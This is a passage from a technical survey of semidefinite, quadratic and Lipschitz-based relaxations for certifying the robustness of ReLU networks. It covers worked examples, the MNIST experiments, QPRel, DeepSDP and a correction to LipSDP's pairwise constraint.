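The vector E has length 1, and the value of a variable in the relaxation is the component of its vector along E. In a true execution, every vector is a multiple of E, with X = xE and Z = zE. The relaxation also allows vectors that point in other directions. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, points out that P has rank one exactly when every vector is a multiple of E.

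The input constraint becomes |X|² ≤ (l + u)(X·E) − lu. Completing the square turns it into

|X − ((l + u)/2)E| ≤ (u − l)/2,

so X lies in a ball centred on the axis. The ball meets the axis at the heights l and u, where X cannot tilt at all. In between it can, and it can tilt most at the midpoint.

For a general neuron, let the vector S represent the pre-activation s, so that S is the weighted sum of the neuron's input vectors plus bE. The equation z(z − s) = 0 becomes Z·(Z − S) = 0, so Z is perpendicular to Z − S. By Thales' theorem, Z lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to S, with centre S/2 and radius |S|/2. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s leave only the part of the sphere at or above height max(s, 0), which Zhang calls a spherical cap.

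The highest point of the sphere lies at its centre's height plus its radius, so the semidefinite program allows z to be at most

(s + |S|)/2.

The true output has almost the same formula, ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its relaxation on this identity. The canonical relaxation in effect replaces |s| with |S|, the length of the vector S. A vector is at least as long as its height, so this can only raise the limit. The excess is (|S| − |s|)/2, which is the height of the cap. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) uses this height as an upper bound on a neuron's relaxation gap, and observes that no constraint directly restricts the angle between an input vector and E.

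This is why the program needs an upper limit on P[x²]. Without one, X could be arbitrarily long at any given height, and the limit on z would be infinite. A tighter limit on P[x²] reduces how far X can tilt.

### One neuron, where the triangle is tighter

Let z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 2. The input constraint is x² ≤ x + 2, so the semidefinite program allows z up to (x + √(x + 2))/2. The triangle relaxation allows z up to 2(x + 1)/3.

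| Input x | True output | Triangle limit | Semidefinite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.366 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At x = 0, the semidefinite upper bound is √2/2. The vectors E = (1, 0), X = (0, √2) and Z = (√2/2, √2/2) attain it. They satisfy Z·(Z − X) = ½ − ½ = 0, and |X|² = 2 is the largest value the input constraint permits.

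The same matrix describes an input that is √2 or −√2 with equal probability. The correct ReLU outputs for these inputs are √2 and 0, which average to this value, √2/2. But −√2 is below the allowed minimum of −1. The constraint (x + 1)(x − 2) ≤ 0 still holds on average, because its left side is √2 at x = −√2 and −√2 at x = √2.

For a single neuron, the semidefinite program's upper limit on z is never tighter than the triangle's. The two limits coincide when l = −u. Otherwise, the semidefinite limit is a curve that joins the endpoints of the triangle's upper edge and lies above it in between, which can loosen a bound. For example, the triangle gives the exact maximum of z − 2x/3, 0.667, while the semidefinite program gives 0.708.

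The relaxation is loose even for a neuron that is always on. With x between 1 and 2, it allows an output of 1.541 at x = 1.5, where the true output is 1.5. It is therefore better to use the simpler equations for stable neurons. For unstable neurons, a verifier can add the triangle's upper edge as a constraint in the semidefinite program. The looseness is specific to this program. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) cites a proof that other semidefinite relaxations are exact for one neuron.

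### Two neurons, where the semidefinite program is tighter

The semidefinite program has an advantage when neurons share inputs. In the network with two hidden neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives 3.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the input vectors. The input constraints reduce to |X₁| ≤ 1 and |X₂| ≤ 1. The pre-activation vectors are S₁ = X₁ + X₂ and S₂ = X₁ − X₂. Adding the limits for the two neurons gives

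z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (|S₁| + |S₂|)/2.

S₁ and S₂ are the diagonals of the parallelogram with sides X₁ and X₂, so their lengths depend on each other:

|S₁|² + |S₂|² = 2|X₁|² + 2|X₂|² ≤ 4.

Under this condition, |S₁| + |S₂| is largest when both lengths are √2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

The program attains this value. Take X₁ = E = (1, 0) and X₂ = (0, 1), so that S₁ = (1, 1) and S₂ = (1, −1). The tops of the two spheres are Z₁ = (1.207, 0.5) and Z₂ = (1.207, −0.5), whose heights add up to 2.414. The dot products of these vectors give the optimal matrix:

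| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **z₁** | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| **z₂** | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

The first row gives x₂ = 0, but the entry for x₂² is 1. If we read the entries as averages, x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The outputs are 1.707 and 0.707 when x₂ = 1, and they swap when x₂ = −1. The true outputs are 2 and 0 when x₂ = 1, and they also swap when x₂ = −1. This time both inputs are allowed, but the outputs violate the ReLU constraints. For the first neuron, z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) should be 0, but it is −0.5 when x₂ = 1 and 0.5 when x₂ = −1. These values average to 0, so the averaged constraint still holds.

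The semidefinite program reduces the relaxation gap from 1 to 0.414. This is enough to settle the query that the linear program left open, in which the correct class has a constant score of 2.5. The margin is now at least 2.5 − 2.414 = 0.086, which proves the property. With a constant score of 2.3, the semidefinite program would fail to prove the property, although the true margin is 0.3.

The coupling is easiest to see at the input x₁ = x₂ = 0. The triangle relaxation lets z₁ and z₂ each range from 0 to 1 independently, so the pair can be anywhere in a square. In the semidefinite program each output is at most half the length of its pre-activation vector. The parallelogram identity then gives

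z₁² + z₂² ≤ (|S₁|² + |S₂|²)/4 ≤ 1,

so the pair lies in a quarter of a disc. Either neuron can still reach 1, but only if X₁ and X₂ are parallel. One diagonal is then zero, and so is the other neuron's output. Raghunathan and colleagues plot the corresponding sets at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and find the same pattern.

### The gap for random weights

The advantage grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, weights chosen at random from 1 and −1, and an objective that sums the outputs. The linear program's maximum is at least md/2, while the semidefinite program's is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, with probability 1 − exp(−(m + d)). When m = d, the ratio of the linear program's maximum to the semidefinite program's therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

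The linear part of the proof needs only one feasible point. Each pre-activation is a sum of d terms of size at most 1, so it lies between −d and d. Under the triangle relaxation, each neuron can output d/2 at x = 0, so the m outputs can add up to md/2.

For the semidefinite part, let X₁, …, X_d be the input vectors, S₁, …, S_m the pre-activation vectors and Z₁, …, Z_m the output vectors. The argument has four steps:

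1. Each Zᵢ lies on a sphere that has Sᵢ as a diameter and passes through the origin, so |Zᵢ| ≤ |Sᵢ|.
2. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Then |S₁|² + … + |S_m|² ≤ ‖W‖²(|X₁|² + … + |X_d|²) ≤ ‖W‖²d.
3. The height of each Zᵢ is at most its length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the m heights is at most √m times the square root of |Z₁|² + … + |Z_m|², and hence at most √m·‖W‖·√d.
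4. A standard result on random matrices bounds ‖W‖ by a constant times √m + √d, with the stated probability. Multiplying by √(md) gives m√d + d√m.

The first three steps hold for any weights. In the two-neuron example, ‖W‖ = √2, so they give a bound of 2√2, or about 2.83. This is weaker than the program's optimum of 2.414 but tighter than the linear program's bound of 3.

The relaxations differ because of how errors add up. The linear program takes the worst case for each neuron separately, where all d inputs shift the neuron's value in the same direction. With random weights, no single input vector can produce this worst case for many neurons at once. The second step accounts for this by limiting the combined length of all the pre-activation vectors.

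In this setting the semidefinite bound also exceeds the true maximum by at most a constant factor. For a random input with coordinates 1 and −1, a typical pre-activation has size about √d, so the outputs sum to order m√d. Choosing each coordinate's sign to match the sum of its weights gives a total of order d√m. The true maximum is at least the larger of these totals, and the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times that. However, trained weights are not random, and a margin adds some outputs and subtracts others, so the theorem does not predict how many images a verifier can certify.

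### Several layers

In a deeper network, the tilted output vectors of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the errors can build up. Suppose the neuron with input between −1 and 2 feeds a second one, y = ReLU(z). Since z is never negative, the real network has y = z. At x = 0 the semidefinite program allowed z to reach 0.707, but with the limits 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 it allows y to reach ⅓ + 1/√3, or about 0.911. This maximum occurs when Z has height 0.667 and length 1.155, which makes it slightly lower but longer than the Z that gives 0.707. The second ReLU turns part of that length into height. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues observed the same trend on random networks with two inputs, where the canonical bound loosened as they added neurons or layers.

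Limits on the hidden neurons reduce this effect because they restrict the length of each vector. Raghunathan and colleagues computed these limits with interval arithmetic, and report that without them the program failed to certify more than 90% of images. Their printed formulas don't replace negative limits with zero. Without that step, a single neuron that is always off can leave the program with no feasible point.

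### The 2018 experiment

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, allowing perturbations of up to 0.1 in the infinity norm. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these had been trained in earlier work to have a small certified bound on its gradient, and the other to do well under a linear relaxation. The third had three hidden layers and was trained on adversarial examples, without being tailored to any verifier.

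They ran each method on the same 1,000 test images. The certified error is the share of images without a certificate, and it is an upper bound on the true error under the worst allowed change. A projected gradient descent attack gave a lower bound.

| Network trained for | Error under attack | Certified error, SDP | Certified error, LP | Certified error, gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
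| Linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Resistance to attack | 9% | 18% | 100% | does not apply |

The linear program was useful only on the network trained for it, and the gradient bound had the same limitation to a lesser degree. The semidefinite program gave meaningful results on all three networks, and it beat each of the other methods on the network trained for that method. Raghunathan and colleagues link the linear program's failures to unstable neurons. For a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons switched phase in the network trained for the linear relaxation, compared with 75% in the one trained for the gradient bound.

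On the third network, 9% of the images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The certified images had an average margin of 4.5 after the attack, compared with 1.2 for the uncertified ones. Some of the undecided images may therefore have counterexamples that a stronger attack would find.

Later work suggests that much of the remaining gap came from the relaxation's settings. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) ran the three networks again on 500 test images. They used an equivalent semidefinite program, a different solver and limits on the hidden neurons computed with CROWN, a bound propagation method.

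| Network trained for | Error under attack | Certified error, SDP | Certified error, LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 13.6% | 14.8% | 60.5% |
| Linear relaxation | 18.8% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| Resistance to attack | 6.6% | 9.0% | 73.4% |

The undecided share on the third network fell from 9% to 2.4%. Dathathri and colleagues credit the tighter limits with closing most of the gap on all three networks. That is plausible for the third, but the other two have only one hidden layer, where interval arithmetic already gives exact pre-activation bounds over a box of inputs. Some other difference between the experiments probably helped on those two. The linear program also did better than in 2018, but it still failed to certify most images on the two networks not trained for it.

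In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image to solve the semidefinite program with MOSEK on a four-core processor, and about 5 minutes to solve the linear one. At that rate, solving the semidefinite program for 1,000 images takes more than 17 days on a single machine.

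## Bounds from multipliers: convex quadratic programs and matrix inequalities

Much of the computation in solving the semidefinite program comes from its matrix variable, which has a row for every neuron. Multipliers give bounds on the same exact quadratic program without lifting it. They turn constraints into penalties in the objective, and any admissible choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. A verifier can fix them in advance and solve a fairly quick problem for each image, or it can optimise them, which takes more computation but gives a tighter bound.

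### Constraints as penalties

Suppose the exact program minimises f(v) subject to g₁(v) ≤ 0, …, g_m(v) ≤ 0, where v holds all the network's variables. Choose a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 for each constraint, drop the constraints and minimise

f(v) + λ₁g₁(v) + … + λ_m g_m(v)

over all v. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so the new objective is at most f(v). Allowing further points can only lower the minimum. The new minimum is therefore a lower bound on the true one, whatever the multipliers, a fact known as weak duality. The new problem is a Lagrangian relaxation, and the search for the multipliers with the highest bound is the dual problem. The multiplier of an equation can have either sign, because its term is zero at every feasible point. When the exact program maximises, the signs flip and the result is an upper bound.

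The network with two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂, shows how little machinery such a bound needs. To bound z₁ + z₂, take the multiplier 1 for x₁² ≤ 1, ½ for x₂² ≤ 1, and 1 for each of the two product equations. For all real numbers x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂,

2.5 − z₁ − z₂ = (1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²) − z₁(z₁ − s₁) − z₂(z₂ − s₂)
+ ½(x₁ − 1)² + (z₁ − ½(1 + s₁))² + (z₂ − ½(1 + s₂))²,

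as expanding the right side confirms. In a true execution on an allowed input, the first two terms are non-negative, the two products are zero, and squares are never negative. So z₁ + z₂ is at most 2.5. This beats the triangle relaxation's bound of 3, and anyone can check it by hand.

Better multipliers lower the bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.414. These multipliers are 0.707 for each product equation, 0.854 for x₁² ≤ 1 and 0.354 for x₂² ≤ 1. Duality explains why the semidefinite program gave the same bound. A quadratic function is at least t everywhere exactly when a symmetric matrix built from its coefficients and t is positive semidefinite, so the dual of a quadratically constrained program is a semidefinite program. This dual is also the dual of the lifted program, and the two programs have the same optimum if either has a strictly feasible point and the optimum is finite.

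The bound depends on how the constraints are written as well as on the multipliers. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attach multipliers to the network's equations, s = Wh + b and z = φ(s), where φ is any activation function, and keep lower and upper limits on every variable. Each penalty is then a sum of terms with one variable each, so the inner problem splits into a separate small problem for every neuron. A subgradient method improves the multipliers, and the user can stop it at any step with a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the method as sound but incomplete. Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers for this form give the same bound as the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately, which is 3 in the example. Multipliers on the product equations z(z − s) = 0 can do better because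 these equations contain terms such as z₁x₂ and z₂x₂, which link neurons that share an input.

### QPRel: multipliers fixed in advance

Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming*, choose the multipliers once per network, before looking at any image. They also turn the query round. Instead of fixing a radius and minimising the margin, they look for the nearest input to x̄ at which a rival class ties or wins, measured in the 2-norm. Their relaxation, QPRel, penalises only the product equations and keeps the linear constraints:

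minimise |h₀ − x̄|² + λ₁h₁·(h₁ − W₁h₀ − b₁) + … + λ_L h_L·(h_L − W_L h_{L−1} − b_L)

subject to c·h_L + c₀ ≤ 0 and, for every hidden layer i,

hᵢ ≥ 0, hᵢ ≥ Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.

This is a quadratic program (QP) in the network's own variables, with one multiplier per layer. The penalty is non-negative at every feasible point, because both factors of each product are non-negative, and it is zero for every true execution. The square root of the optimum is therefore at most the true distance to the rival class, so no input closer than this bound can be classified as the rival class. Increasing a multiplier never lowers the bound.

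In the example, the nearest input to the origin with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2 is (1, 0), at distance 1. By symmetry, QPRel has a solution with x₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ = 1, which leaves x₁² + 2λ(1 − x₁) to minimise over x₁ ≤ 1. For λ up to 1, the minimum is 2λ − λ², at x₁ = λ.

| Multiplier λ | Solution x₁ | Squared distance | Penalty | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.661 |
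| ½ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = ½ the solution sets both neurons to 1 at the input (0.5, 0), where the network gives 0.5 for each. The penalty for this mismatch raises the certified distance from 0.5 to 0.866. At λ = 1 the solution's neuron values match the network's, and the bound is exact.

Large multipliers have a cost, because they make the objective nonconvex. For one hidden layer, completing the square rewrites its quadratic part as

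|x|² + λ(|z|² − z·Wx) = |x|² − (λ/4)|Wx|² + λ|z − ½Wx|².

Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The expression is non-negative for all x and z exactly when λ ≤ 4/‖W‖². In the example, ‖W‖² = 2, so the program is convex up to λ = 2, well above the value at which the bound becomes exact.

For deeper networks, Kuvshinov and Günnemann set λ₀ = 1 and prove that convexity requires λᵢ ≤ 4λᵢ₋₁/‖Wᵢ‖² for every layer. They also prove that convexity is guaranteed if λ₁ ≤ 2/‖W₁‖² and λᵢ ≤ λᵢ₋₁/‖Wᵢ‖² for every later layer. They search between these limits for large multipliers that keep the program convex, testing each candidate with a Cholesky factorisation, a fast, standard check that a matrix is positive definite. They run the search once and use the resulting multipliers for every image and every rival class.

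Both limits shrink quickly with depth. If three layers each have spectral norm 3, the third multiplier can be at most 64/729, or about 0.088, and the guarantee only covers values up to 2/729, or about 0.003. The relaxed network can then depart from the real one in its last layers with almost no penalty.

### How good the best convex program can be

The best bound that QPRel reaches with a convex objective equals the optimum of the dual problem, in which the linear constraints also become penalties. Kuvshinov and Günnemann prove this by considering each choice of λ. If λ makes the objective nonconvex, the dual's inner minimisation is unconstrained and its value is minus infinity, so that λ cannot improve the dual bound. If λ makes the objective convex, penalising the linear constraints with the best multipliers gives the same value as keeping them, because convex quadratic programs with linear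 constraints have no duality gap.

The theorem concerns a dual with one multiplier per layer. Using one multiplier per neuron, which QPRel does not do, would leave the exact program unchanged but could raise the dual bound.

Kuvshinov and Günnemann also bound the gain from a better choice of λ. The bound is the penalty at the computed solution, evaluated with the difference between the largest multipliers the necessary condition allows and those in use. This bound can be loose. In the example with λ = ½, it allows the squared distance to rise by 1.5, while the actual rise is 0.25.

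QPRel needs no pre-activation bounds, but they help because they let the program include the upper edge of each triangle. However, the bounds hold only within a chosen radius γ of x̄, and the nearest misclassified input, whose distance is unknown, may lie outside it. Let d(γ) be the distance that the program returns with bounds computed for radius γ. The smaller of γ and d(γ) is always a certified distance, because the nearest misclassified input either lies farther away than γ or is feasible for the program, in which case d(γ) cannot exceed its distance. Since d(γ) falls as γ grows, the best certificate is where d(γ) = γ, which a binary search can find.

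The method is poorly suited to the infinity norm. The objective becomes a new variable m, with (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² ≤ m for every input, so it has no quadratic term in x to balance the penalty, and no positive multiplier gives a convex program. Kuvshinov and Günnemann restore convexity by adding μ times the sum of the terms (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² − m, which the constraints keep at or below zero. They set μ to 1/(2n) for n inputs. This μ replaces λ₀ = 1 in the convexity conditions, so the limits on all the multipliers shrink by a factor of 2n, which is 1,568 for images of 784 pixels.

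### QPRel against linear and semidefinite methods

Kuvshinov and Günnemann compared QPRel with CROWN and with ConvAdv, a method based on the triangle relaxation. They used the correctly classified images among 120 training images of handwritten digits. They tested dense networks with two, four or eight hidden layers of at most 50 neurons, and a larger convolutional network. They also trained a copy of each network for robustness. The table gives average certified distances in the 2-norm for six of the eight networks.

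| Network | Training | QPRel | QPRel without pre-activation bounds | CROWN | ConvAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ordinary | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 layers | robust | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 8 layers | ordinary | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 layers | robust | 1.78 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.13 | 0.01 | not run | 0.06 |
| Convolutional | robust | 1.57 | 0.02 | not run | 1.37 |

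QPRel had the highest average certified distance on every digit network, but not always the highest median. On the robust four-layer network, the median was 1.770 for CROWN and 1.689 for QPRel. The column without pre-activation bounds shows that the multipliers alone certify almost nothing in the deep networks, which fits the way the convexity conditions shrink. QPRel took about 6 seconds per image on the ordinary two-layer network, against 0.1 for CROWN and 0.8 for ConvAdv, and about 40 minutes on the ordinary convolutional network, against 2.4 for ConvAdv.

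For the infinity norm, they added the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, but only on the two-layer networks. Here the table gives the radius at which each method certified half of the images and the average time per image.

| Training | QPRel | CROWN | ConvAdv | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.014 (5.5 s) | 0.011 (0.09 s) | 0.011 (0.9 s) | 0.024 (5,095 s) |
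| robust | 0.048 (4.7 s) | 0.105 (0.09 s) | 0.099 (0.8 s) | 0.165 (5,443 s) |

The semidefinite relaxation certified the largest radii but took about an hour and a half per image, including ten steps of a search for the radius. QPRel was roughly a thousand times faster. But on the robust network, CROWN certified twice QPRel's radius in a fiftieth of the time, so there is little reason to use QPRel for this norm.

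### DeepSDP: multipliers as variables

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, let the solver choose the multipliers for each query. Their method, DeepSDP, comes from control theory, where engineers have long replaced an awkward component of a system by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. For a ReLU layer with pre-activations sᵢ and outputs zᵢ, these are:

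| Constraint | Applies to | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = 0 | each neuron | any sign |
| zᵢ ≥ sᵢ | each neuron | non-negative |
| zᵢ ≥ 0 | each neuron | non-negative |
| (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − sᵢ + sⱼ) ≤ 0 | each pair of neurons | non-negative |

The first three rows are the exact encoding. The last row is new and couples neurons, including neurons in different layers. It holds because all neurons apply the same function, whose slope lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. If bounds show that a neuron is always on, zᵢ ≥ sᵢ becomes an equation, and the solver can choose a multiplier of either sign for it.

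The step from these constraints to a proof is the S-procedure. Suppose several quadratic functions are non-negative on every true execution. If some non-negative combination of them, added to a quadratic function S, is at most zero for all real vectors, then S is at most zero on every true execution. DeepSDP writes this as a matrix inequality,

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. P contains the multipliers for the input set, Q those for the neurons, and S describes the required output property. Each M rewrites its part in terms of one vector (h₀, …, h_L, 1). To see why the inequality is a proof, multiply it on both sides by this vector for a true execution. The first two terms give non-negative numbers, so the third must give a number that is zero or negative, which is the property.

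The inequality is linear in P and Q, so finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program. For the property a·f(x) ≤ d, d can also be a variable, and minimising it gives the best certified upper bound. If a is chosen so that a·f(x) is the rival class's score minus the correct class's, a negative d proves robustness. Solving one program per face gives a polytope that encloses the whole output set, and a variant finds an enclosing ellipsoid. Multipliers that satisfy the inequality prove the property, but a true property may have no such multipliers, so DeepSDP is sound but incomplete. The solver's multipliers satisfy the inequality only up to rounding and need a small repair before they prove the property. SDP-FO, the solver with which Dathathri and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment, also optimises multipliers.

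The identity that proved z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5 is a certificate of this kind, and DeepSDP lowers the bound to 2.414 by optimising the multipliers. Adding the coupling constraint does not improve this bound because the semidefinite program's optimal matrix already satisfies it, with the entries for (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂ − s₁ + s₂) combining to −1. Fazlyab and colleagues also found in their experiments that coupling neurons within a layer did not help, although coupling neurons across layers did.

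Their main comparison used random networks with ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers, with 100 networks at each depth. The task was to find an upper bound on the output when each input could move by up to 0.2. A mixed-integer program supplied the exact maximum for one and two layers.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear program |
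|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

With two layers, DeepSDP's bound was 24% above the exact maximum and the earlier relaxation's was 34% above. With five layers, DeepSDP's bound was 18% lower than the earlier relaxation's, but there were no exact values to show how loose either bound was. Their five-layer running times were similar, at 165 seconds for DeepSDP and 208 for the earlier relaxation, while the linear program took almost no time. DeepSDP's advantage over the earlier relaxation comes at least partly from coupling pairs of neurons, but the number of multipliers this requires grows with the square of the number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most pairs were redundant but could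 not tell in advance which ones mattered. They did not test any trained classifiers.

They did test a trained controller, a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons that imitates a slower optimisation-based controller for a system with two state variables. They wanted to verify that the system, once inside a given square, stays there for ever. DeepSDP computed a polytope containing every state reachable from the square in one step. If this polytope lies inside the square, the system cannot leave the square at any later step. The largest square for which this worked extended 0.65 from the origin in each coordinate, while the permitted states extended to 5.

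### Tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions

A sector is the region between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β, described by (z − αs)(z − βs) ≤ 0. The graph of a ReLU lies on the edges of the sector with slopes 0 and 1, so the inequality holds as an equation. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s then select the correct half of each edge. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope a instead of zeroing them, can be encoded exactly in the same way, using the sector with slopes a and 1.

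Tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, passes through the interior of its sector, so quadratic constraints can only enclose the curve in a region. Pre-activation bounds shrink this region. If s lies between −2 and 2, the sector's slopes are tanh(2)/2 = 0.482 and 1, so at s = 1 the constraints allow any output from 0.482 to 1, while the true value is 0.762. If s lies between 1 and 2, the slopes are 0.482 and 0.762, and the output also lies between tanh(1) = 0.762 and tanh(2) = 0.964. At s = 1.5, the constraints then allow any output from 0.762 to 0.964, while the true value is 0.905. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest intersecting several sectors anchored at different points of the curve.

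The sigmoid equals ½ + ½tanh(s/2), so constraints for tanh apply to it after rescaling. DeepSDP's general rule bounds the sigmoid's slope between 0 and 1, but the slope never exceeds ¼, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. The wider range keeps the verifier sound but loosens its bounds.

The quadratic program for a tanh network is incomplete even before relaxation, unlike the one for ReLU, because its global optimum may be a point that no execution of the network produces. Splitting the range of s shrinks the region around the curve but never reduces it to the curve. We don't know how loose DeepSDP is for tanh in practice, because all its experiments used ReLU. The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues avoids the enclosing region by keeping the true function in each neuron's small problem, but its bound is still limited by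 treating neurons separately.

### LipSDP and its correction

The same technique can bound a network's Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) call this version LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. A single upper bound K on the constant can be used to certify many images. If the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least m at some input, the prediction cannot change within a 2-norm distance of m/(√2·K) from that input.

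LipSDP compares two executions of the network through the constraint that Wang and colleagues used for deep equilibrium models, Δz(Δz − Δs) ≤ 0, where Δs and Δz are the changes in a neuron's pre-activation and output. Give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T. For a network W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ if the matrix with block rows

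(−ρI, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, −2T + W₂ᵀW₂)

has no positive eigenvalue. The biases cancel in the differences, so they do not appear.

The original paper offered three variants. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for each pair of neurons,

(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ − Δsᵢ + Δsⱼ) ≤ 0.

This inequality is false, although it resembles DeepSDP's coupling constraint. Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample with two ReLUs. The input of the first rises from −1.5 to 0, so Δs₁ = 1.5 and Δz₁ = 0. The input of the second rises from 0 to 1, so Δs₂ = 1 and Δz₂ = 1. The left side is then (−1)(−1 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is positive.

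DeepSDP compares two neurons within one execution, which correspond to two points on the same activation curve. LipSDP-Network compares two changes that start at different points on the curve, where the same change in input can have different effects. The original proof shifts the activation function so that each neuron's change starts at zero, then applies a lemma for neurons with identical functions, but the shifted functions are no longer identical. This problem does not affect DeepSDP's constraint, which *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) restates with the coupling included.

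The error makes the verifier unsound, as a second counterexample from Pauli and colleagues shows. Their network has one input and two tanh neurons, and computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. In their version both neurons have the input weight −1, with different biases, so Δs₁ = Δs₂ for any two inputs. The coupling constraint then reduces to (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≤ 0, which forces the two neurons to change by the same amount. The output depends on the difference between them, so the program concludes that it never changes and certifies a Lipschitz constant as close to zero as one likes. The true constant is about 0.93. With one multiplier per neuron the matrix inequality gives exactly 1, a valid bound, and the simple product of the layers' spectral norms gives 2.

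The fully coupled program can match a simple lower estimate, the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, even when its bound is invalid. In the tanh example, both are 0. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the program's bounds were almost equal to this estimate and took this as a sign of tightness. Their main comparisons with other methods are unaffected because they used the two sound variants. Their timings also remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron took 12 minutes for a network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, which they split into blocks of five layers. They then multiplied the blocks' bounds.

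The form in use now has a diagonal T with non-negative entries. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) repeats the correction, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states the diagonal requirement explicitly. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies this form to a network that predicts flows in an electricity grid. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the original lemma as the source of LipSDP's multipliers. An implementation based on the 2019 paper should leave out the pairwise terms.

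Recent work keeps the diagonal form but computes bounds faster or adapts them to a region of inputs. ECLipsE splits the large matrix inequality into a sequence of small ones, layer by layer, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which recasts the program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives every neuron its own slope range, which tightens the bound when the inputs are restricted to a region. A ReLU's range shrinks to the single value 1 if it is always on in that region, or 0 if it is always off.

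## When the semidefinite bound is exact, and how extra constraints tighten it

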